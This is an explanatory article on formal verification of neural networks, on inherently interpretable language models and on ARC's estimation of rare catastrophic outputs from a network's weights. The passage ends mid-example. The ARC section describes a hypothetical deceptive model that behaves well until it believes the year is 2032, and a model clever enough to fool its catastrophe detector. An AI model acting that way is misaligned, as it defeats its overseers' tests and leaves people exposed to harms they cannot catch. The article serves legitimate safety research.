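Splitting helps because a ReLU unit is easy to handle once the verifier has determined whether it is on or off. Sometimes the interval bounds already show which. If they don't, the verifier may have to try both possibilities, which means two cases for one undecided unit, four for two and 2^n for n. For the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network, that could be about 2 × 10^90 cases. Many combinations can't occur, though, and a good verifier rules out large groups of them at once.

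Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input violates a property is NP-complete. Part of the proof is a way to turn any 3-SAT puzzle into a network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition "p or q or r" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all n conditions, so its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. (A few extra units deal with inputs between 0 and 1.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly too. This is a result about the worst case, and the networks people actually train may be much easier.

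### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, tries to avoid splitting. If the state of every unit were fixed, the network would be linear, and a standard algorithm called the simplex method could search for an input that violates the property. Reluplex starts this search without fixing the units' states. It lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, repairs the inconsistency, and splits on that unit only after five repairs. Once it had split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined the states of all the others.

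Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 units between input and output. Reluplex checked 171 combinations of network and property, covering ten properties. It proved the property in 130, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on five. Proving the first property took about 110 hours for the 41 networks on which Reluplex succeeded. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so Katz and colleagues did not claim that its answers were completely guaranteed.

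One of the 36 violations was a real fault, in which a network's output differed from the original table, and the team planned to retrain that network. The other 35 were all violations of the second property, that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The team later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The fault in those cases was therefore in the specification, and recognising this required an understanding of the system.

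### Correct outputs and actual collisions

The ten properties don't include avoiding a collision. In the situations the third property covers, two aircraft flying straight at each other at the same height would meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The property is still worth proving, because a network that violated it would give obviously bad advice, but the proof doesn't show that the aircraft would miss each other.

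In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) object that most research on ACAS Xu analyses the networks alone, although avoiding a collision depends on a whole series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. They therefore analysed the networks and the aircraft together, working backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them. They found the system unsafe even under assumptions that favoured it: perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly, and an intruder that only flies straight.

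### The 2026 competition

Verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex. Their developers compare them each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, from July. Three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving 139 and finding violations in 47. They had 116 seconds for each problem and often needed only about two.

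The winner, α,β-CROWN, also combines bounds with splitting, but its bounds are formulas instead of fixed numbers. In the small example, h₁ is never more than 0.5x, and h₂ is never more than 0.5 − 0.5x. When the verifier adds these limits, the x cancels out and leaves y ≤ 0.5 without any splitting. Graphics processors can do these calculations quickly for large networks.

Over the whole main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a violation in the rest. Its results varied a lot between types of problem:

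| Networks | Weights in each | What the verifier had to settle | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | whether reworded sentences keep their label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | the ten properties | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | whether tiny changes to an image alter its label | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | the same | 160 of 200 |
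| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | the same | 18 of 18 |

The 94% depends heavily on which problems people submit. Almost a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and a deliberately simple verifier called SuperSimple solved 46% of all the problems. The VGGNet16 result is impressive given the network's size, but each proof covers only one photograph and limited changes to its pixels, sometimes to a single pixel.

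The verifiers also have bugs. NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. On the vision transformers, the verifier ACT reported proving all 200 properties, far more than any other. That might be a real advance, but the designers of those problems warn that the set may not expose false proofs, because they removed most images with known violations. Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually have to produce proofs that a separate program can check, much as Isabelle/HOL checked the proof of seL4.

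AI is already helping to build these tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to create the verifier Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 problems solved.

### How far this is from a frontier model

A model with a trillion weights is about 7,000 times the size of VGGNet16. The vision transformers are a closer comparison, because they are related to the networks behind language models. α,β-CROWN failed on 77 of those 200 problems, and a trillion-weight model would be about 13 million times the size of the largest of these transformers.

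Faster verifiers and computers could narrow that gap, but they would not supply a specification. The ACAS Xu networks had an unusually good one, because the original table gives the right scores for every situation it lists. Image classifiers have no such table, so researchers start with a photograph that a person has labelled and require that small changes to it leave the label the same, which avoids having to define what a cat looks like. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that most work in the field had been about this kind of property. Proving such a property helps against someone who tampers with an image, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer for a new photograph.

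The sentence classifiers are the closest the competition comes to verifying a language model. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. The other recognises medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers reworded every sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box containing all the versions, and asked whether the classifier gave the right label everywhere in the box. It did in 418 cases and failed in 662.

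Even the 418 proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers. A new rewording could also fall outside the box. The classifier has just two possible answers, one of which is right, and nobody has a comparable way to list the acceptable replies to an open-ended request.

### Storing the inputs a network gets wrong

Aviation regulators want more than proofs of ten selected properties. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, aim for a system that agrees with the original table at every point. Their method, a variant of one that other researchers introduced in 2021, is simple:

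1. Train a network on every entry in the table.
2. Run it on every entry and compare its advice with the table's.
3. Store each entry the network gets wrong, together with the correct advice.
4. In flight, round the situation to the nearest entry. If it is on the stored list, use the stored advice. Otherwise, use the network's.

The result matches the table at every entry, and a worse network only makes the list longer. Overfitting, where a network memorises its training data and does badly on anything new, does no harm here because the system never receives an input outside the table.

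Christensen and colleagues tried this on two simplified, open-source systems based on early ACAS prototypes. The system for horizontal turns has 40 networks, each covering 53,792 entries, and the one for climbing and descending has 9 networks, each covering about 4 million. The first system's networks were right on 99.65% of entries, leaving roughly 7,500 exceptions to store. The second's were right on 97.77%, leaving roughly 800,000. The complete systems take up 4.8 and 223 megabytes, respectively, and give advice in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

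They compare these sizes with the 4 gigabytes that a table for the real system needs, which makes the saving look larger than it is because the simplified systems have far fewer entries. A plain list of the correct advice, with one byte per entry, would take about 2 megabytes for the horizontal system and 35 for the vertical one, less than the Safety Nets use. They estimate that more compact storage could reduce the vertical system's storage to about 20 megabytes. The method might still save a lot of memory at full scale, where one part of the table could have over a billion entries, but they haven't tested it at that scale.

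The guarantee also covers only the listed entries, and real aircraft are nearly always somewhere between them. The original system blends the scores of neighbouring entries, whereas this one rounds to the nearest. The 2021 version avoided the problem by using verifiers, including Reluplex, to check the network across 304,000 small regions and storing the regions where the proof failed. It did this only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time until the aircraft are at the same height. Even for the listed entries, the guarantee is only that the advice matches the table, so if the table's advice would lead to a collision, a Safety Net will give the same advice.

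The method needs a finite list of inputs, a known right answer for each, and enough time to run the network on all of them. The vertical system has about 36 million entries, which a computer can easily check. A language model has far too many possible prompts to test them all, and there would be little need for the model if a table of the right replies already existed.

### Networks that control something for a long time

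Bak and Tran complained that a proof about one output doesn't cover what happens over time. Two papers from late 2026 address this for other kinds of system. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) look for a set of states that a system can never leave once it is inside. Suppose a network controls a heater, and a verifier proves that whenever the room is between 18 and 22 degrees, it will be between 18.5 and 21.5 degrees a minute later. The second range lies within the first, so the proof applies again every minute. If the room starts between 18 and 22 degrees, it will be in that range at every one-minute check, however long the heater runs.

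Song and colleagues treat the controller and the machine it controls as one large network and use α,β-CROWN for the proof. α,β-CROWN can handle only box-shaped ranges, while the safe states of a complicated machine usually form an irregular shape. They therefore train a second network to convert the machine's state into new coordinates in which the safe set is a box. The conversion is exactly reversible, so a proof in the new coordinates also holds in the old ones.

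Song and colleagues found such a set for all 45 of their test systems. An existing method found none, although its designers built it for a slightly different problem, in which the search can also adjust the controller. Song and colleagues leave the controller unchanged, as a regulator would need when a company submits a finished product. The proof still depends on an accurate mathematical model of the machine.

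Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, work with much larger systems, including a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. They train a neural network to serve as a barrier certificate, a function that separates a system's starting states from its unsafe ones. Checking such a function is usually infeasible with so many variables, but they can do it because their systems are monotone, meaning that raising any variable now never lowers another one later. In a monotone model of traffic, for example, adding cars to one road never leaves fewer cars on another. If the danger is too many cars, one can divide the possible states into a limited number of regions and simulate only the fullest state in each, because every other state in the region leads to no more cars on any road.

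Under some further conditions, the number of simulations grows only in proportion to the number of variables. But engineers have to assume that the system is monotone, usually based on what they know about its physics, because the method doesn't prove it. Language models have no obvious equivalent of this ordering. Adding the word "not" to a prompt can reverse its meaning, so a developer can't test one extreme prompt and conclude that all the milder ones are safe.

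## Language models built to be readable

Verifiers can't yet handle language models, and nobody can write a full specification for one. A less demanding goal is to build a language model so that people can see how it produces its outputs and perhaps correct it. OpenAI tried this by removing nearly all the connections inside small models so that people could trace the rest. The company Guide Labs kept a much larger model mostly unchanged and added a layer near the end that expresses each output in terms of named concepts.

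Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or word fragments) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, which it updates layer by layer. Attention layers copy information from one token to another. The layers between them, called MLP layers, process each token separately, much like the small ReLU network of the first section. At the end, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means the token is more likely to come next.

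In an ordinary, or "dense", transformer, each unit connects to thousands of others and often responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has units, so concepts have to share units.

### Removing almost all the weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the weights furthest from zero in each layer's tables and set the rest to zero. For example, keeping half of the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.05 would give 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. They began training with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

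To test whether this made the models easier to read, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. A program then searched for the smallest circuit that could still do each task. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single units, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. The program replaced every node outside the circuit with its average value, so those nodes carried no information about the input. It stopped at a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

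The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. They were also necessary for the tasks, because the model did much worse when the researchers removed only the circuit.

### How a model closes a string

Python programmers can put text in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works like this:

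1. In the first MLP layer, one unit is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later attention layer, the last token uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
3. A positive value raises the score of a double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

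The second step uses the usual attention formula, which gives each earlier token a share of attention proportional to e^(query × key), where the query comes from the last token and the key from the earlier one. Suppose the query is 1, the opening mark has a key of 5, and 20 other tokens have keys of 0. Since e⁵ is about 148, the opening mark gets 148/(148 + 20), or 88% of the attention. If the second unit is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the last token receives about +0.88 or −0.88, which is enough to tell the two apart.

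This fully explains how the circuit does the task, but not everything its parts do. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges that connect its four main components to the rest of the network.

### An explanation that predicted a failure

Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A flat list such as [1, 2] needs one, and a list inside another list needs two. One attention head (a part of an attention layer) detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. If a second head detects that this average is above a threshold, the model closes two brackets.

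Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two has 0.2, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list is 40 tokens long, the average falls to 0.05, and the model will probably mistakenly close only one bracket. An extra opening bracket in a comment before a flat list will probably make the model close two brackets instead of one.

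Both tricks worked when Gao and colleagues tried them on the full model. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is probably the paper's most useful result, because someone who read the circuit could find a fault that tests on short lists would have missed. The result makes it more likely that dense models count brackets in the same way, but doesn't prove it.

Even these circuits took a lot of work to understand. The researchers chose three that looked simple and spent about a day examining each. In the bracket circuit, they removed some redundant parts by hand and adjusted others to compensate. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the explanation have another 1,217. The researchers only partly understood the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. OpenAI's *Understanding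 neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of the models remain uninterpreted.

### Whether the circuits are the model's own

A small circuit that does a task may not work the way the full model does. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) repeated the work on models trained on simple English stories. He confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that the search for circuits could produce misleading ones.

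In one test, he made up a nonsense task: continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No model had learned to do this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got it right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. With thousands of nodes available, the search can evidently create some abilities just by deleting nodes.

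Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". If the two people are always of opposite sexes, a circuit can choose the pronoun by matching the first person's sex or by taking the opposite of the second person's. Drori searched for circuits 100 times from different random starting points. Many of the circuits failed completely when both people were of the same sex, so they had left out the method the full model used to give the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in such cases.

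Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average, which made the circuits smaller and, he thinks, possibly less faithful. He blames the method used to search for circuits, not sparse training. Gao and colleagues also say their circuits fall short of the strictest tests of faithfulness. The bracket circuit correctly predicted how the full model would behave on new inputs, so it has better support than most and deserves much more trust than a circuit that has only been shown to perform its own task.

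Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the search by examining one weight at a time in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules describing those places, such as "the current word is import or from". To test a rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. They counted the weight as readable if restoring it there undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

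By their strictest measure, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model were readable and 9.6% in Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps a great deal, but most of the remaining weights still have no short description. The rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Nearly all the rules depend on only a few neighbouring tokens, so some of the weights that seem unreadable may have explanations that this method can't express.

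### The cost of sparse models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that graphics processors are fastest when they multiply large solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues see ways to reduce the computing needed, but think that even specially designed chips couldn't make sparse models as efficient as dense ones. They conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the level of frontier models. In their experiments, they found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

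The aim is therefore scientific. Leo Gao (2025), in a forum post with the same title as the paper, hopes eventually to build a fully readable model about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He thinks such a model could greatly help people develop a general theory of cognition. Daniel Kokotajlo asked in reply how the method would scale to larger circuits, such as those for the high-level goals and principles behind a model's important decisions. Nobody has found such a circuit in a sparse model. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people may need AI to understand them, and they accept that some behaviour may have no simple description.

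Using sparse models to interpret dense ones would take less compute. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the numbers inside each model into those of the other. In the sparse model, they found the channel that records whether a string opened with a single or double quotation mark. They changed it from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, but the team suggests using bridges to study narrow, important behaviour in frontier models, such as deception.

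A newer approach avoids sparse training by rewriting each table of weights in a finished dense model as the product of two tables that are mostly zeros. The numbers that pass from one table to the other are the units people try to read. Dense models may also be less tangled than people assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made from a dense model's ordinary MLP units can be as small as circuits made from features extracted by a separate tool. If so, developers may be able to get some of the benefit of sparse training without training a sparse model.

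### A layer of named concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs with about 8 billion weights. Its design comes from concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 for classification. A model that identifies birds, for example, might first estimate wing colour and beak shape, then choose the species from those estimates alone. A person can look at the estimates and correct any that are wrong.

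No existing list of concepts was broad enough for a general language model, so the company made one. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and software grouped the tags into about 33,000 concepts, from broad subjects to specific techniques. A smaller model then used these concepts to label the training text, about 11 billion passages.

In Steerling-8B, the concept layer sits between the last transformer layer and the final scores. It splits the token's list of numbers, h, into three parts:

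h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has a fixed direction, which is a list of numbers as long as h, and a strength between 0 and 1 that depends on the text. The unnamed concepts are meant to cover what the named ones don't. There are about three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and they get their meaning from training, not from labels. The remainder is whatever neither kind of concept captures.

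A word's final score is h · w, where w is the word's own list of numbers. The model multiplies the matching entries of h and w and adds the results, so the score splits in the same way as h does.

Suppose h is (3, 2) and the word is "goal", with w = (2, 1), so the score is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. If the concept "football" has the direction (2, 1) and a strength of 0.9, it supplies (1.8, 0.9) of h. An unnamed concept supplies (1, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0.2, 1.1). The contributions to the score are:

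- "football": 1.8 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.5
- the unnamed concept: 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2
- the remainder: 0.2 × 2 + 1.1 × 1 = 1.5

These add up to exactly 8, which is an advantage because explanations of ordinary models are usually approximate. But the sum is exact only because the remainder is defined as whatever is left, so it would still be right if the concepts were nonsense. The explanation's usefulness depends on how much of the score the named concepts account for and whether their names are accurate.

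### How much the concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues trained the model to match the concept labels, keep named and unnamed concepts from overlapping, and rely on the remainder as little as possible. In the finished model, named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions. This figure doesn't measure how much of an output a person could understand, because it includes the unnamed concepts. In the "goal" example, it would be 81%, although the only named concept contributes 56%.

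The company also tried removing the remainder, which would bring the figure to 100%. Performance fell so much that they kept it.

To check the names, the researchers had a language model compare each concept's name with the words whose scores the concept raises most. It rated the match 3.77 out of 5 on average. People also rated how well 34 of the names fitted lists of words typical of the passages with that label. They gave the company's names 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names written by other people. The names generally make sense, but they can still be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender, so an explanation that mentions only sports would leave out something important.

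### What happens before the concept layer

The concept layer has only about 4% of Steerling-8B's weights. Nearly all the rest are in ordinary transformer layers, which do most of the computation and are no easier to read than those of other models. If the model is asked to multiply two numbers, the concept layer might show that the concept "arithmetic" raised the score of the right digit, but it can't show how the model computed that digit.

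Guide Labs provides two other kinds of explanation. One estimates how much each token of the prompt affected the output. Steerling-8B learned to write by filling in blanks in blocks of text, so it has a trained representation of a missing token to compare each prompt token with. The other finds passages in the training data that resemble the output, though the company doesn't claim that those passages caused it. Both help with checking an answer, but neither shows the steps between the prompt and the output. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that the entire model is understandable.

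OpenAI calls a model readable if a person can follow a calculation from the input to the output, while Guide Labs means that a person can see which concepts make up the final scores. For the string task, OpenAI's circuit shows how the model finds the opening mark and copies its type. A concept layer might show only that a concept related to Python strings was active. But Steerling-8B gives its kind of explanation for every token it writes, on any subject, whereas OpenAI explained a few simple tasks in detail.

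### The measured cost of a concept layer

Many researchers expect a readable model to perform worse. To measure the difference, Madsen and colleagues trained two types of language model, each with and without a concept layer, using amounts of computing that ranged over a factor of about 1,000. They then fitted a curve to the best loss for each amount of computing C:

loss = a × C^(−b)

For ordinary models that write from left to right, b was 0.060, which means ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 13%. With the concept layer, b was 0.070, so the same increase lowers the loss by about 15%. For models that fill in blanks, b rose from 0.053 to 0.072 with the concept layer.

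The company describes this as a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. Taken at face value, the curves are even more favourable, because models with a concept layer would gradually catch up. But the researchers think the steeper slope is partly an artefact. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so it takes up 89% of the weights in a model with 10 million weights and holds back the smallest models most. The data also cover only four levels of computing for each type of model. A more flexible curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, but the actual loss was 2.72. The experiments are good evidence against a rapidly growing penalty at this scale, but they provide little evidence about models thousands of times larger.

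Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Across seven benchmarks, its average was within about 10% of theirs. The result is respectable, but it doesn't show how much the concept layer lowers performance, because the models also differ in their training data and in how they generate text. It is also unclear whether Steerling-8B would have closed the gap with as much computing.

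The model is weak by the standards of 2026. It gets about 44% on a test of school maths problems and 8.5% on a common programming test. Cynthia Rudin argued that readable models usually do as well as opaque ones on data in tables, but nobody has yet shown the same for the most capable language models.

### Readable features in every block

The ParityTransformer (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*) falls between these two approaches. It has a bottleneck before every MLP layer instead of one near the end. Each bottleneck expresses the token's list of numbers as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set. It passes only that combination to the MLP layer, so any feature the layer uses must be in the combination.

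The usual way to get such features is to train a separate tool, a sparse autoencoder, on a finished model. However, the features it finds may not be the ones the model uses. Putting a similar tool inside every layer during training avoids this problem, but storing the feature directions would take an enormous amount of memory.

Mack and colleagues solved this by calculating each direction from the feature's number. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary. Each entry in its direction depends on a fixed set of those digits. The entry is positive if the set contains an even number of ones and negative otherwise. An entry that depends on the first and third digits is positive, because both are ones, and an entry that depends only on the first is negative. If these sets are chosen well, any two directions are guaranteed to be almost at right angles, so the features interfere with each other very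 little. The model then learns what to use each feature for.

The largest ParityTransformer has 1.3 billion weights. It needed 20 billion tokens of training to reach about the same loss as a dense model trained on 3 billion tokens, and each token took longer to process. The researchers estimate that training it took 8 to 14 times as much computing time as training a dense model.

Someone still has to work out what each feature means. A language model's descriptions of the features were somewhat worse than its descriptions of features from sparse autoencoders. The attention layers remain uninterpreted because a bottleneck there produced features that were harder to interpret. The weights of the MLP layers also remain uninterpreted because the bottleneck shows only the inputs to those layers.

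| Model | Size | What people can read | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's sparse transformers | up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | complete circuits for a few simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computing of an equally capable dense model |
| ParityTransformer | 1.3 billion weights | the features that enter each MLP layer | 8 to 14 times the training cost |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion weights | the concepts that make up each final score | average scores within about 10% of models that used 2 to 16 times the computing |

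The last column mixes different measures, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, the penalty seems to rise steeply as people can follow more of the calculation.

### From reading to steering

If a concept has its own direction inside a model, it should be possible to control the model by adding more of that direction. Madsen and colleagues tested this on Steerling-8B near the end of its main training run. They picked 72 concepts at random and tried to make the model write about each one. A language model rated the results from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appeared and from 0 to 2 for the quality of the writing. The overall score was the harmonic mean,

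2 / (1/concept + 1/quality),

which is low if either rating is low.

Steering brought out the concepts more strongly than describing them in the prompt, with a rating of 1.07 against 0.91. But its writing quality was rated only 0.97, compared with 1.59 for prompting, and prompting scored higher overall, 1.156 to 1.020. About a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers steered.

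The researchers' explanation is that training never included this kind of interference, so the model had no way to respond to it. The concept's direction has a clear role in the concept layer, but steering also adds it to earlier layers, where nothing ensures it has the same effect.

They then trained the model further, with four short phases in which they added a concept's direction and rewarded the model for activating the concept and using words typical of it. The overall score rose to 1.148, about level with what prompting had achieved before. In a smaller experiment, further training gave a score of 1.088 without these phases and 1.189 with them, with almost no change on other benchmarks. Making the model steerable therefore required training specifically for control, in addition to labelling the concepts and routing the output through them.

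The ParityTransformer's results are more encouraging, though the models are smaller. Mack and colleagues tried to change its answers on three simple tasks by editing individual features, and needed fewer edits than with sparse autoencoders on a dense model. Steering also damaged its writing less, perhaps because each bottleneck discards whatever its few active features can't represent.

For safety, keeping something out of a model's outputs would often matter more than putting it in. Steerling-8B can suppress a concept by steering away from it and lowering the scores of the words it makes more likely. When the researchers simply subtracted a concept about publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, so they changed the method to leave such words alone. A suppressed idea could still reach the output through an unnamed concept, through the remainder, or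 in different words.

The labels are also poorly suited to the behaviour that worries safety researchers most. Only about eight of the 33,732 labels concern alignment. Adding more would help only up to a point, because the program assigns labels from the text alone. It can recognise a passage about fraud, but it would probably label a passage containing a convincing lie about a bank as "banking".

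## The Alignment Research Center and predicting behaviour from weights

Paul Christiano's group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is looking for an algorithm that calculates from a network's weights how often the network would do something catastrophic, even if that happens too rarely for any test to find. ARC wants the algorithm to work without labels, because a label can show that a model is writing about banking without showing that the model is lying.

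ARC has beaten sampling at a simple version of this task, but only on networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything.

### Failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* starts from a simple plan for making a model safe. Developers build a catastrophe detector, perhaps a group of language models that investigate each output and mark it 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. They then look for the kinds of input that cause the most catastrophes, and train the model to cause fewer. The plan has two weaknesses. A model smarter than the detector could fool it. The developers also need to know the average mark, and if catastrophes are rare enough, a random sample will almost always average exactly zero. Most of ARC's recent work is about estimating that average.

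An event that happens once in a billion inputs still matters, because it can become much more common when the inputs change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To catch it with a test, testers have to write documents that convince it the year is 2032, and a capable model may spot a mistake such as the wrong president. Testers could instead randomize the details they can't guess, so that a tiny fraction of the documents is convincing, but they would probably never draw one of those. An estimator that works from the weights might still find three units that each detect one detail, and show that the model would misbehave if all three switched on together.

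ARC has a similar example with numbers. Suppose the detector marks an output 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding this out by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each with about a million runs, or about 3 million in all, and multiply the results.

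This works only if the conditions are independent. If all three held exactly when the model believed it was 2032, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. ARC worries about this kind of model, so the estimator has to determine from the network's structure whether the conditions are independent, rather than assume that they are.

In early experiments at ARC, Hilton and a visitor, Gabe Wu, tried to estimate how often a language model would rank a chosen word, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. The models had one to four layers and about a million weights. The true frequencies lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and each method could use about as much computing as 100,000 runs of the model. The best method that used the model's internals split the numbers in the last hidden layer into two parts and recombined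 parts from different runs, which turns n runs into n² artificial ones. It was more accurate than plain sampling. But the most accurate methods treated the model more or less as a black box. They changed the inputs to make the word likelier, then corrected the result for the change. After this, ARC moved to theory and simpler networks.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's main conjecture is that a method based on a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling, if it has a good enough explanation of the network. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every choice of weights an explanation π, such that for every tolerance ε

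E_c[ ( G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)] )² ] ≤ ε² × E_c[ Var_x[M_θ(c, x)] ]

The symbols mean:

- θ is the list of weights, and M_θ is the network with those weights, including the catastrophe detector at the end.
- x is a random input, and c, the "context", is another.
- π is the explanation, which may be about as long as the list of weights but not much longer.
- ε sets the accuracy. A smaller ε demands a better estimate and allows more time.
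- G(θ, π, c, ε) is the estimate for context c.
- E_x and E_c are averages over all values of x and c, and Var_x is the variance of the output as x varies.

G must also finish in about the time that 1/ε² runs of the network would take. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging that many random runs. With ε = 0.01, for example, sampling would use 10,000 runs. If the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its variance is 0.25, so sampling would have a typical error of √(0.25/10,000), or 0.005, which G must match in about the same time.

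ARC's first version of the principle had no context, which left a loophole. If a network fails on 0.3% of inputs, an "explanation" that just states that number is short and accurate but explains nothing. In the final version, the explanation π must be fixed before anyone draws the context c at random. If c is 100 bits long, it has about 10³⁰ possible values, far too many for π to list an answer for each. So π has to contain something that helps with contexts in general.

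π doesn't have to make sense to a person, because only G has to use it, and ARC expects trained networks to contain structures too complicated for anyone to follow. Researchers can still score an explanation by how accurate G's estimates are for a given amount of computing.

Finally, G must be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't formally defined. Its best illustration is a network that takes n bits and outputs 0 or 1. A rough analysis of the weights suggests an average output of 0, but G runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator must return 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero for large n, because nothing in its analysis implies that the other inputs also give 1. ARC believes that if the network does always output 1, there is a short explanation of why. G may use that explanation only if π supplies it.

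The reason for this ban is that a deceptive model's behaviour in tests is no guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, applies the same ban to a network's parts: researchers may not assume that two units are correlated in general because they were correlated on 100 samples. He describes the aim as breaking a frightening object "down into pieces that can't conspire against you".

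ARC aims only to match sampling because some facts about a network have no explanation. Suppose the output depends on just 10 of the input bits, in a way that is otherwise as good as random, and happens to be 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those bits. The 49% can't be derived from any theory, so G can only try as many combinations as it has time for, which is barely better than sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling even in such cases would do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

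Nobody can yet prove or refute the principle as a whole, because "mechanistic" has no definition. Researchers can still test particular cases by building an estimator and comparing its errors with those of sampling.

### Following a bell curve through a network

The verifiers for collision-avoidance networks pass a whole range of inputs through a network, one layer at a time. ARC's estimators pass a probability distribution through a network in a similar way.

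Here is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Each comes independently from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1:

- a₁ = ReLU(x₁)
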